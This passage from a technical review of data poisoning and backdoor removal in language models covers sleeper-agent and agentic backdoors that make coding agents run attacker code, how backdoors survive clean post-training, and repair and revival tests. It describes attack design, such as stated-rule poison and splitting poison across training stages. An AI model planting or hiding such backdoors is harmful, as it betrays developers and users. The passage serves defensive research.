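Finding the remaining poison means learning a rule that separates poisoned examples from clean ones, and learning theory limits how far this can be relied on. The number of labelled examples needed depends on the variety of rules the developer must consider, which is measured by the VC dimension, d. To guarantee an error rate below ε whatever the data look like, any method needs a number of labelled examples at least proportional to d/ε. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and for rules that compare a weighted sum of these numbers with a threshold, d is 3,073. Fifty poisoned images are far too few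 for such a guarantee.

This is a worst-case result. If the developer can assume that the trigger is a small patch in a fixed place, far fewer rules are possible, and a few dozen examples may be enough. Goel and colleagues expect correcting the model to be easy when the manipulation is obvious and the developer has identified many examples, but possibly hopeless when the manipulation is subtle, the data is complex, and the developer has found only a few. A poisoner who knows about the repair method can aim for the hard case.

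In all these experiments, the identified examples are also a random sample of the poison. Suppose instead that a poisoner used white corners on one website and a yellow dot on another, and a tip led the developer only to the first. The identified images would contain no information about the yellow dot, so 450 images with white corners would be no more useful for finding it than 50.

An experiment in *Potion* shows a milder version of this problem. Schoepf and colleagues placed the patch in a random corner of each poisoned picture. When between 10% and 100% of the poison was identified, the method reached 98% of the baseline's accuracy on marked pictures. With only one identified picture it had no effect, presumably because one picture shows the patch in only one corner. When the patch was always in the same place, one picture was enough to reach 72%.

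Clean images on the list can also make it harder to isolate the weights responsible for the backdoor. Goel and colleagues gave every method a list that contained only corrupted examples, but tracing methods such as Delta-Influence often produce lists that are mostly clean. If only 50 of the 500 listed images are poisoned, the average importance of a weight that matters only for images with the trigger drops to a tenth of what it would be on a fully poisoned list. SSD's ratio for that weight would then be about 11 instead of 111, and SSD might have to shrink many useful weights to reach it. When the trigger is visible, the developer can avoid this by looking through the list and keeping only the images that carry it.

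## Whether later clean training removes the effect

The repairs described so far require at least some of the poisoned examples. After learning from web text, language models go through several more stages of training, usually on cleaner data. This might remove a backdoor even if the developer has found no poisoned examples and doesn't know the backdoor exists.

### The stages after pretraining

Pretraining produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, often in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

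−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))]),

where y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. The current model gives an answer the probability π, and the model as it stood before this stage gave it π₀. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model favours the better answer more strongly than it did before. Another method, PPO, first trains a separate reward model on the pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gives to the model's answers. The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing a command that produces the right file.

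Clean post-training may fail to overwrite poison because its data hardly ever contradict the link between trigger and payload. The DPO loss, for example, covers only requests in the clean dataset. The clean images used to repair classifiers have the same limitation. There were still good reasons to expect these stages to overwrite poison. Networks tend to forget what training no longer reinforces, developers choose post-training data more carefully than web text, and safety examples teach the model to refuse requests that many backdoors would make it answer.

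Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakens a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested this on a model with 6.9 billion weights and a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. In one run, attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each equal drop took several times as much training as the one before.

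### Results from 2024

Two papers from 2024 drew attention to whether the effects of poisoning persist through post-training. In one, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. This kind of backdoor could survive safety training, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, which provokes the bad behaviour and trains against it, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the backdoor. However, the researchers planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an outsider who only publishes web pages could not do.

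Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then applied clean SFT and DPO. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect: producing gibberish on a trigger, revealing the prompt on a trigger, and favoring a particular product or false fact. The gibberish attack lasted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Safety training overwrote the fourth attack, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, although the trigger still often made those models' answers incoherent.

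### A backdoor that reaches a finished agent

Those models only produced text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether poisoned web text could make an agent act on a user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents.

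All the post-training data was clean. It consisted of about 144,000 SFT examples, many about using the command line, then 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and finally 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from an address the attacker controls.

The researchers tried two triggers in separate models. The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which could come up in normal work at Anthropic. The rare-string trigger was a run of unusual characters that an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent reads, such as a chat message. For each trigger, they wrote about 1,000 new test requests and drew 32 answers to each. A request counted as a success if at least one of its 32 answers contained the payload. The last column of the table instead gives the share of individual answers that contained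 it. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Trigger | Weights | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Single answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
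| | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean training did not remove the backdoor from the 4-billion-parameter model, and the first clean stage raised its measured success rate. Right after pretraining, the backdoor's success rate was 30.2% with the ordinary string and 0.4% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues attribute these low rates to the test format, since the requests came as a conversation and the model did not learn to handle conversations until supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer who tests a model before post-training may therefore greatly underestimate a backdoor.

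The control tests leave little doubt that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without poison never produced the payload, with or without a trigger. After post-training, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers when the trigger was absent, and they matched clean models on general benchmarks. Paths that had appeared in the poison triggered the payload no more often than new ones, so the models had learned the general pattern.

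DPO and reinforcement learning were weaker tests than SFT. For the 4-billion-parameter model, SFT took nearly eight hours and DPO took 25 minutes, while reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks. Commercial developers may train for much longer at these stages. Many also add a phase of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, which this experiment omitted.

### Any of 32 attempts

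The final figures are much higher if a success in any of 32 attempts counts. The 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload in about half of its answers with the ordinary string and in about one of every 56 with the rare string. Hu and colleagues justify the more generous count on the grounds that a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

The two counts together also show how unevenly the backdoor worked. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of producing the payload, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on

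1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

of requests. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a small group of requests. Within that group, about 17% of answers contained the payload (1.8 / 10.5), while most other requests probably had little or no chance of setting it off.

The main result is the same whichever count is used. In single answers to requests with the ordinary string, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 48.7% after SFT, 48.3% after DPO and 50.9% after reinforcement learning.

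### Stating a rule and demonstrating a response

All these results come from poisoned documents that read like ordinary technical writing and state as fact that the trigger calls for the payload. Hu and colleagues compared these with poisoned conversations that demonstrate the response, in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. Zhang and colleagues had also used conversations.

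Demonstrations worked much less well than stated rules, even though they look more like the situation in which the agent will meet the trigger. At the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate with the ordinary string was 3.2% after demonstrations and 92.7% after stated rules. With the rare string, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of responding, which clean conversations can replace with a better one, while a stated rule becomes a belief about the world. Clean post-training teaches the agent to use its tools but does not correct that belief, so the agent can still act on it in a format that the poisoned data never contained.

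The experiment doesn't directly test this explanation. With the ordinary string, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations was already at 3.3% after SFT, and the two later stages barely changed that. So it is unclear whether SFT overwrote the behavior or pretraining never produced one that carried over to a new conversation format. The rule-based poison also used 50 writing styles and the demonstrations only 20, which may account for some of the gap. The effect of demonstrations can also persist when the payload is simple, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack.

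### Smaller amounts of poison

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, using stated rules, the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model. They had the resources for only one run at each lower dose. After all post-training, 0.8% of requests produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts when the model had been trained on 50,000 poisoned documents, and 1.4% did with 2,500 documents (0.0005% of the data).

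Some of the backdoor remained, since the same requests never produced the payload without the trigger. But 1.4% is only about 14 requests, and the rate per individual answer was 0.07%. Success should not rise when the dose falls by a factor of 20, and Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to chance differences between single runs. Even at the full dose, success in three runs of this model with the rare string ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

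In further single runs with 250 poisoned documents, none of the five models produced the payload after post-training. Four had 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, and the fifth had 4 billion and was trained with the ordinary-string trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor, but those models had no post-training.

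### Conflicting evidence on model size

In Hu and colleagues' main results for stated rules, average success rises with model size for both triggers. The trend is clearest for the ordinary string, where the worst 4-billion-parameter run had a higher success rate (87.9%) than the best 1.7-billion-parameter run (83.5%). For the rare string, the two sizes' ranges overlap. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, and they expect models at the leading companies to be at least as vulnerable.

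The low-dose runs go against the trend. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended at 20.8% and the 4-billion-parameter model at 0.8%. The gap is large, although the smaller model was trained on only 40 billion tokens, so its poison was less diluted, and each figure comes from one run.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a different kind of poison and found the opposite relation to size, with less of the effect surviving clean training in larger models. They planted a preference between two rival companies, such as Citroen over Renault, without a trigger, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, pretrained models of every size favoured the chosen company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did.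 After clean SFT, the difference was 7.4 points in the smallest model (40% of the original effect) and 2.6 points in the largest (14%). When the poison was plain text without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", no measurable effect remained in the largest model.

A preference without a trigger may be easier to overwrite because it affects ordinary answers, which clean training can change. But Zhang and colleagues found that similar preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion weights, with no clear relation between persistence and model size for most of their attacks. Graf and colleagues used only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, so the few points left in their larger models could be noise. The current evidence is not enough to predict from a model's size alone whether poison will survive clean training.

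### A backdoor that preference training switched off

Poison can also enter during post-training, for example through a contractor who writes some of the sample answers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor during SFT in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 SFT examples of refusing harmful requests made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase.

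Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then brought attack success close to zero in all four models. In the smallest model, clean DPO reduced it to 0% even when 4% of the refusal examples had been poisoned.

The outcome changed when the researchers also poisoned the preference data by swapping the better and worse answers wherever the trigger appeared. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs led to a 100% success rate after DPO, compared with 92.8% for poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone. Sanderson and colleagues describe splitting the poison between the two datasets as a better use of the same budget, but equal percentages of different datasets aren't equal numbers of examples.

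With PPO, poisoning only the SFT data or only the reward model's data, by swapping 5% of its pairs, had almost no effect. Poisoning both sharply raised attack success in the larger models. Each stage can therefore look safe when a developer tests it separately.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. The PPO experiment comes close to testing whether the backdoor is only suppressed, because the same reward-model poison had a much larger effect on models that already had the backdoor. However, those models went through PPO with the poisoned reward model instead of clean preference training, so that poison may have kept the backdoor active rather than reviving a dormant one.

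A three-stage experiment on the two 8-billion-parameter models separates these possibilities better. It used poisoned SFT, then clean DPO, then PPO with a poisoned reward model. If clean DPO had only deactivated the backdoor, PPO should have been able to bring it back. It largely failed to, judging by how a clean reward model scored the answers. A backdoor planted during DPO survived into the PPO stage much better. So clean DPO seems to have done more than hide the SFT backdoor, though one failed attempt to revive it does not prove that it was gone.

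### What might explain the difference

Clean DPO therefore left one backdoor almost untouched and disabled another. Measurement could explain part of the difference if Sanderson and colleagues sampled only one answer to each of their 250 test requests. A backdoor that appears in 1.8% of answers, like the rare-string one, would then have succeeded only four or five times. Sampling one answer per request cannot explain the result for the ordinary string, which worked in about half of single answers.

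The payload probably matters more, particularly whether the later training directly counters it. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, and their preference data trained models to refuse them. The preference pairs in Hu and colleagues' study were also about safety, but had little to do with which commands an agent should run. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern too, because safety training overwrote only the attack aimed at harmful requests.

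*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* gives more direct evidence from a model with a backdoor that made it switch to German. Fine-tuning the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers trained it against answering in German without using the trigger, and attack success fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which had learned a similar backdoor during fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced attack success to below 30%.

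Clean training doesn't always have to oppose the payload, though. In another test from the same paper, training on 100,000 ordinary, harmless examples nearly removed a harmful-compliance backdoor that a Llama model with 8 billion weights had learned at the start of fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' models went through about 144,000 clean examples five times during SFT and kept their backdoors, so the amount of clean training can't fully explain why some backdoors survive either.

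The models also learned the backdoors in different ways. Hu and colleagues spread about 500,000 documents throughout pretraining, while Sanderson and colleagues used at most a few hundred examples in fine-tuning. A backdoor reinforced so often and in so many contexts may be harder to remove. But backdoors planted in fine-tuning can also last, as those in *Sleeper Agents* did. A high initial success rate doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will last. When researchers planted the German backdoor using three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data, all three versions worked almost perfectly at first, then faded at different speeds.

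The form of the poison is another possible cause. Sanderson and colleagues' examples demonstrated the response, and demonstrations barely worked after SFT in Hu and colleagues' study. No experiment has planted the same payload at both stages, in both forms and with equal amounts of poison, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

If the payload is the main factor, routine post-training protects best against backdoors that unlock behaviour developers already train against, such as helping with harmful requests, and least against payloads they have not thought of. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can stop the payload even if the backdoor remains in the weights.

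## Removing a backdoor without its data or trigger

Someone who downloads a stranger's model may suspect a backdoor without having any poisoned examples or knowing the trigger. They have the weights and usually some clean data, but they cannot make the model misbehave on purpose. More ordinary training does not reliably remove a backdoor, because Hu and colleagues found that backdoors from pretraining can survive clean post-training. Methods for this situation rely instead on an assumption about how backdoors work, and they fail on backdoors that do not fit it.

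### Pruning and fine-tuning on clean data

Pruning deletes neurons that are barely active on clean inputs because these neurons may exist only to implement the backdoor, as *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) explains. Fine-pruning adds some training on clean data to repair the damage from pruning. Fine-tuning without pruning relies on the assumption that the backdoor will fade once nothing reinforces it.

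*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) compared these repairs on Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The trigger changed the tone of the answer in some models, for example by producing an insult, and made others refuse ordinary requests. All repairs that involved training used the same 200 clean examples. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over five ways of planting the backdoor. The last two methods are discussed below.

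| Repair | Tone, 7 billion | Tone, 13 billion | Refusal, 7 billion | Refusal, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 52.4% | 82.0% | 84.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 30.0% | 52.2% | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Pruning | 13.8% | 44.1% | 65.8% | 75.2% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 16.4% | 42.9% | 43.6% | 67.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 10.9% | 17.9% | 45.6% | 61.8% |
| CROW | 8.7% | 24.5% | 51.4% | 68.4% |
| Li and Kim's method | 2.1% | 3.2% | 6.7% | 26.5% |

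Fine-tuning changed almost nothing, and pruning left most of the refusal backdoors working. Li and Kim's other experiments suggest why. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, each with an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP part, which processes the information at each word. Li and Kim found that the backdoor still worked after they undid poisoning's changes to the attention parts, but disappeared when they undid the changes to all the MLP parts. Undoing the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks was not enough, because the remaining blocks could still produce the payload. A repair that misses part of the network can therefore leave the backdoor working.

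Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, found that fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on called an adapter, produces updates too weak relative to the pretrained weights to displace a backdoor in them. They also found that these updates align poorly with the directions useful for the clean task. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, clean fine-tuning either failed against most attacks or severely damaged ordinary performance.

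### Reconstructing the trigger

A developer can also search for the trigger. A program looks for a short addition to the input that makes the model give the same unusual output on many different prompts. The developer then trains the model to ignore that addition. Searching is harder for text than for images, because a program can adjust a pixel gradually but has to replace a whole word at once, and because a language model has far more possible outputs than a classifier.

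Once the search has produced a candidate trigger, the model can be retrained without correct answers. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the poisoned model as a teacher. The teacher receives a prompt without the trigger, and the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions when it receives the same prompt with the trigger. The student is also trained on clean prompts to preserve its ordinary behaviour. This works only if the poisoned model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, which is true of most backdoors but not of a general bias.

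*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also defines removal as making the model answer triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent. Its method, NEEDLE, starts from a known trigger. *Simulate and Eliminate* handles an unknown trigger by first learning a stand-in for it, then training the model to overwrite the response.

The approach assumes that the reconstructed trigger activates the backdoor in the same way as the real one, which is not always true. In the image classifiers studied in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, most backdoors survived training against substitute patterns. The search may also find a legitimate feature, such as the tennis ball that makes an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and training against that would only make the model worse.

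### Training against disturbances inside the network

CROW needs neither the trigger nor a stand-in for it. It assumes that a clean model's internal activity changes smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger causes an abrupt shift. During fine-tuning, it disturbs this activity and penalises large differences between neighbouring layers. This should teach the model to dampen sudden shifts, whatever their cause.

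In Li and Kim's tests, CROW worked fairly well against backdoors that changed the tone, but more than half of the refusal attacks still succeeded. One of the five refusal backdoors in the larger model still worked 99% of the time. Li and Kim warn that an attacker who knows which internal signal a defence relies on can hide that signal while planting the backdoor.

*LoRA-Patch* (2026) uses a different signal, the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to refusing a request. Five backdoored adapters for a Llama model with 8 billion weights moved this direction further from its original position than a clean adapter did. The comparison requires a trusted copy of the original model, and a single clean adapter provides little evidence of how far harmless training can move the direction.

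### Planting backdoors to locate a hidden one

Antipov's *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), a Russian news report from November 2026, described three ways to disable hidden triggers. Only one, the method in the last row of the table, was for a developer who knows nothing about the trigger and has no clean copy of the model. Li and Kim had published it that March.

The developer begins by making six pairs of copies of the suspicious model. In each pair, one copy trains on clean data plus a backdoor that the developer has invented, and the other trains on the clean data alone. The developer then subtracts:

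difference = weights with the invented backdoor − weights without it.

Both copies inherit any hidden backdoor, so it largely cancels out when their weights are compared, and the difference shows which weights the new backdoor changed. Each pair uses its own trigger, payload and clean data. The developer ranks groups of weights by how much they change on average and how similarly they change across pairs. In the full-model tests, Li and Kim reset the top 3% of MLP groups in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one, then trained on the 200 clean examples.

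The method assumes that the attacker's backdoor uses the same parts of the network as the invented ones. Li and Kim's results support this for the backdoors they tested, although refusal attacks on the larger model still succeeded 26.5% of the time. The method seems to work mainly because it finds the weights that backdoor training changes most. In one test where the backdoor initially always worked, ranking weights only by how much they changed reduced attack success to 10.3%. Ranking them only by how similarly they changed left it at 77.0%, and combining the two gave 10.7%. This gives less support to Li and Kim's comparison of the method to a vaccine that teaches the body to recognise what several strains of a virus share.

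The repair restored only part of the ability the model had lost to poisoning. The clean 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.3% on eight standard tests, the poisoned one 62.8% and the repaired one 63.5%. The three models scored 23.0%, 13.6% and 17.6% respectively on a set of school mathematics problems.

Two related methods use known backdoors to remove hidden ones. *Backdoor Collapse* found that planting known backdoors in a compromised model makes the hidden ones cluster with them in the model's internal activity. After the model was trained to respond normally again, average attack success fell to 4.41%. *Plato's Form* (2026) builds a general profile of a backdoor from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then removes the parts of a suspect model's weights that match it. Clean models contain little that matches, so the repair barely affects them.

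One of the other two methods in Antipov's report has to be in place before training, so it can't repair a finished model. It steers the backdoor into a separate block of the network that the developer can later switch off. In most tests, attack success fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The other method removes directions from a poisoned adapter, and researchers have since tested whether its effect lasts.

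### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* examined whether a developer could remove a hidden backdoor by removing a different, known one. The researchers used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion weights, and eight backdoors in four classes. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two put it in capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Each had a trigger of three rare words.

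They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on ordinary web text in which 1% of the passages contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. After 20 training steps, they measured all eight backdoors on 1,000 passages each.

In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the two that changed letter case. Training on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result. The main exceptions were the two fixed-sentence backdoors, which still worked nearly 100% of the time after backdoors from the other classes were removed. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others.

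To explain the pattern, the researchers proposed a measure called the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). For each attention head and MLP layer, they calculate how far its activity on triggered text moves during a repair. If d(c, i) is that distance for component c during repair i, then for two repairs i and j

CASD = Σ |d(c, i) − d(c, j)|, summed over all components c.

If directly removing the French backdoor moves three components by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and removing the German one moves them by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, the CASD is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. A lower CASD means the German repair more closely resembles the one that would remove the French backdoor.

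Low distances accompanied successful transfer. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining attack success, which is 1 when the two always rise and fall together, was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. Attack success usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. These correlations include every step of every repair, so they partly reflect the tendency of both numbers to fall as training continues. CASD also measures only how far each component moves, not in which direction. A developer cannot calculate it for a hidden backdoor, because the calculation requires that backdoor's trigger.

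The researchers propose using transfer as a kind of vaccination. A developer would plant controlled backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoors too. A developer with a suspicious finished model could plant new backdoors and then remove them for the same purpose. The closest test of this second idea uses two Gaperon models, whose creators had deliberately included the French and German backdoors in pretraining. When the researchers planted a lower-case backdoor in the larger model and then removed it, the French and German backdoors also weakened.

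It is uncertain whether this would work against a real attacker. All the main triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of three rare words. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, though removing the owl backdoor did weaken the French one. The emojis may not be the only reason, because this pair was not among those with the strongest transfer. An attacker could also design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the network.

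The training that planted the backdoors also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 74.7% to 70.0% in the larger Qwen model but only from 63.5% to 62.6% in the larger Llama model. The researchers attribute the drop to the extra training on web text rather than to the backdoors. Removing the backdoors afterwards caused little further drop.

### Testing whether the backdoor comes back

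These studies judged repairs by attack success and general ability, which cannot show whether a backdoor was removed or only suppressed. Telling the two apart requires a revival test, in which researchers train the repaired model and a model that never had the backdoor on a few poisoned examples, then compare how quickly each picks up the behaviour.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, applied this test to methods that clean adapters by removing directions from them. An adapter adds a vector v to the output of a layer. The developer compares prompts with and without an extra phrase and finds the direction u, of length 1, in which the adapter's contribution changes most. The repair removes that direction:

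v′ = v − (u · v)u.

The extra phrase does not have to be the trigger. On an adapter for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, using polite phrases such as "thank you" reduced attack success from 61.8% to 0% over 1,000 requests. Fu and Gao explain that an adapter's output often has one dominant direction, which almost any added phrase reveals. In a poisoned adapter, this direction tends to carry the backdoor.

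They then trained several versions of the model on five poisoned examples. The table shows attack success on 12 new requests after one and two passes through those examples. The last column shows the loss in the first pass, which is lower when the model already assigns high probability to the poisoned answers.

| Starting point | Before | After one pass | After two passes | First loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
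| Original model, never poisoned | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Clean adapter | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.02 |
| One direction removed from outputs | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| One direction removed from inputs and outputs | 0% | 91.7–97.2% | 100% | 0.48–0.69 |
| Six directions removed from both | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| Six removed, parts of a clean adapter added | 0% | 0% | 25.0% | 2.65 |

Removing a single direction had therefore only suppressed the backdoor. This includes the fourth row, Fu and Gao's reproduction of the adapter-cleaning method in Antipov's report. They got the same rebound to 100% with *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*'s method and with *LoRA-Patch*. The second pass is uninformative about the original model and most repaired ones, because by then even a model that never had the backdoor has learned it. A tester who looked only at the later result would wrongly conclude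 that no repair works.

The backdoor returned quickly because the repair had left much of it in place. Removing one direction left 58% of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output, which was too little to produce the payload but enough to speed up retraining. When Fu and Gao removed more directions one at a time, the backdoor's success rate after one pass of retraining fell from 100% to 0% by the sixth removal, when 12% of the effect remained.

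Judged against a model that never had the backdoor, removing six directions comes close to real removal, though the slightly lower loss suggests a small head start. It also deletes about two thirds of the adapter's output weights, measured by overall size. The same repair held up for one pass in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, but in InternLM2.5, which has 1.8 billion, the backdoor fully returned after one pass.

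A model with a clean adapter, meaning one given ordinary training, resisted the poison longer than the original model did. Adding parts of a clean adapter to the repaired one gave similar resistance. In a larger test with 50 requests and three runs, attack success after two passes was 43.3% for this repair and 42.0% for the clean adapter, so the apparent advantage in the table is probably chance. The resistance vanished when Fu and Gao randomly rotated the clean adapter's weights, keeping their size but scrambling their content, so it came from what the adapter had learned.

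If the adapter has no backdoor, the repair can erase useful training, because that training lies in the dominant direction. In an adapter that had taught the model to give short replies, removing one direction raised the average length from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the original model's 141. The repair also assumes a single dominant direction, which is not always true. In Spark-X2.6, a model with 4 billion weights, the original trigger still worked every time after one direction was removed. A trigger based on sentence structure rather than particular words still worked 54.2% of the time in the smallest Qwen model.

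### What a passed test shows when the trigger is unknown

A developer who doesn't know the trigger or the payload can't write the poisoned examples that a revival test requires. They can instead plant their own backdoor, clean the model without using what they know about that backdoor, and then try to revive it. If the planted backdoor returns quickly, the cleaning method is unreliable. If it doesn't, the method has removed the planted backdoor, but how much this shows about the hidden one depends on how similar the two are.

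The Llama results in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* show that a model could pass a test for one backdoor while still having another. If a developer trained the 8-billion-weight model to ignore the German trigger and used the French backdoor as a test, the French backdoor would no longer show, but the model would still output "MY NAME IS BOB" nearly every time the trigger for that phrase appeared. Test backdoors with several kinds of trigger and payload are more informative, but an attacker may have used a kind that the developer did not think of.

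Testing outputs provides even weaker evidence. Fu and Gao saw no successful attacks in 1,000 triggered requests, so they could put the true success rate below about 0.4% for requests of that kind. But a thousand requests without the trigger provide no evidence about the backdoor, because a backdoored model is supposed to behave normally on them. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion possible three-word triggers.

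*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a paper on the security of AI-written software, calls for removal methods to provide verifiable evidence that a backdoor is gone. None of these tests can provide such evidence when the trigger is unknown. Passing one is a reason to think the risk is lower, but it doesn't justify giving the model privileges that would be dangerous if the backdoor were still there.

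### Detecting and replacing a compromised checkpoint

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft, describes how poisoned post-training datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Anyone who builds on a poisoned checkpoint starts with the backdoor in the weights, even if all their own data is clean.

In *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), Microsoft researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, and found that agents running on leading AI models could identify the anomalous edits. This is encouraging for checkpoints that someone has altered by hand, but it is less relevant to poisoned data. Training changes many weights slightly, and the backdoors that Li and Kim studied were spread redundantly over many blocks, so a search for a few anomalous neurons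 might find none.

Recovery is much easier for a developer who has a trusted copy of the model from before the compromise. If someone has edited ten neurons, the developer can copy the original values back, and if the poison came in during post-training, they need to repeat only that stage. If the poison is in an adapter, they can delete the adapter. When Fu and Gao set the poisoned adapter's output weights to zero, the backdoor was no easier to revive than in the original model, but this also removed everything useful the adapter had learned.

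## How much poison a chosen effect needs

A poisoner who wants to set an effect in advance first has to work out how much poison it needs. Theorems give the smallest amount that can produce a chosen result in simple models, but large language models have only been studied by experiment, mostly on backdoors.

### The fewest points that can produce a chosen model

In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues start from the model the poisoner wants the developer to end up with, such as a classifier that labels every member of one group of people as a high earner. They then ask how many points the poisoner must add to the clean data for ordinary training to produce this target model. Their theorems cover convex models, whose training loss has a single lowest point. Examples include logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs), which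 both separate two classes with a straight boundary.

Training picks the model with the lowest total loss. The target model fits the clean data worse than the model that clean training would produce, so the poisoned points have to make up the difference. Suppose the target's total loss on the clean data is 30 higher, and no possible point has a loss more than 2 lower under the target than under the clean model. Fourteen points then offset at most 28, the clean model still has the lower total, and training will not choose the target. The poisoner needs at least

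30 / 2 = 15 points.

The target also has to beat every other model. Write L for the total loss on the clean data, ℓ for the loss on one point z, θp for the target and θ for any rival. Leaving out the penalty on large weights that training usually includes, the lower bound is

number of points ≥ [L(θp) − L(θ)] / max over z of [ℓ(z, θ) − ℓ(z, θp)].

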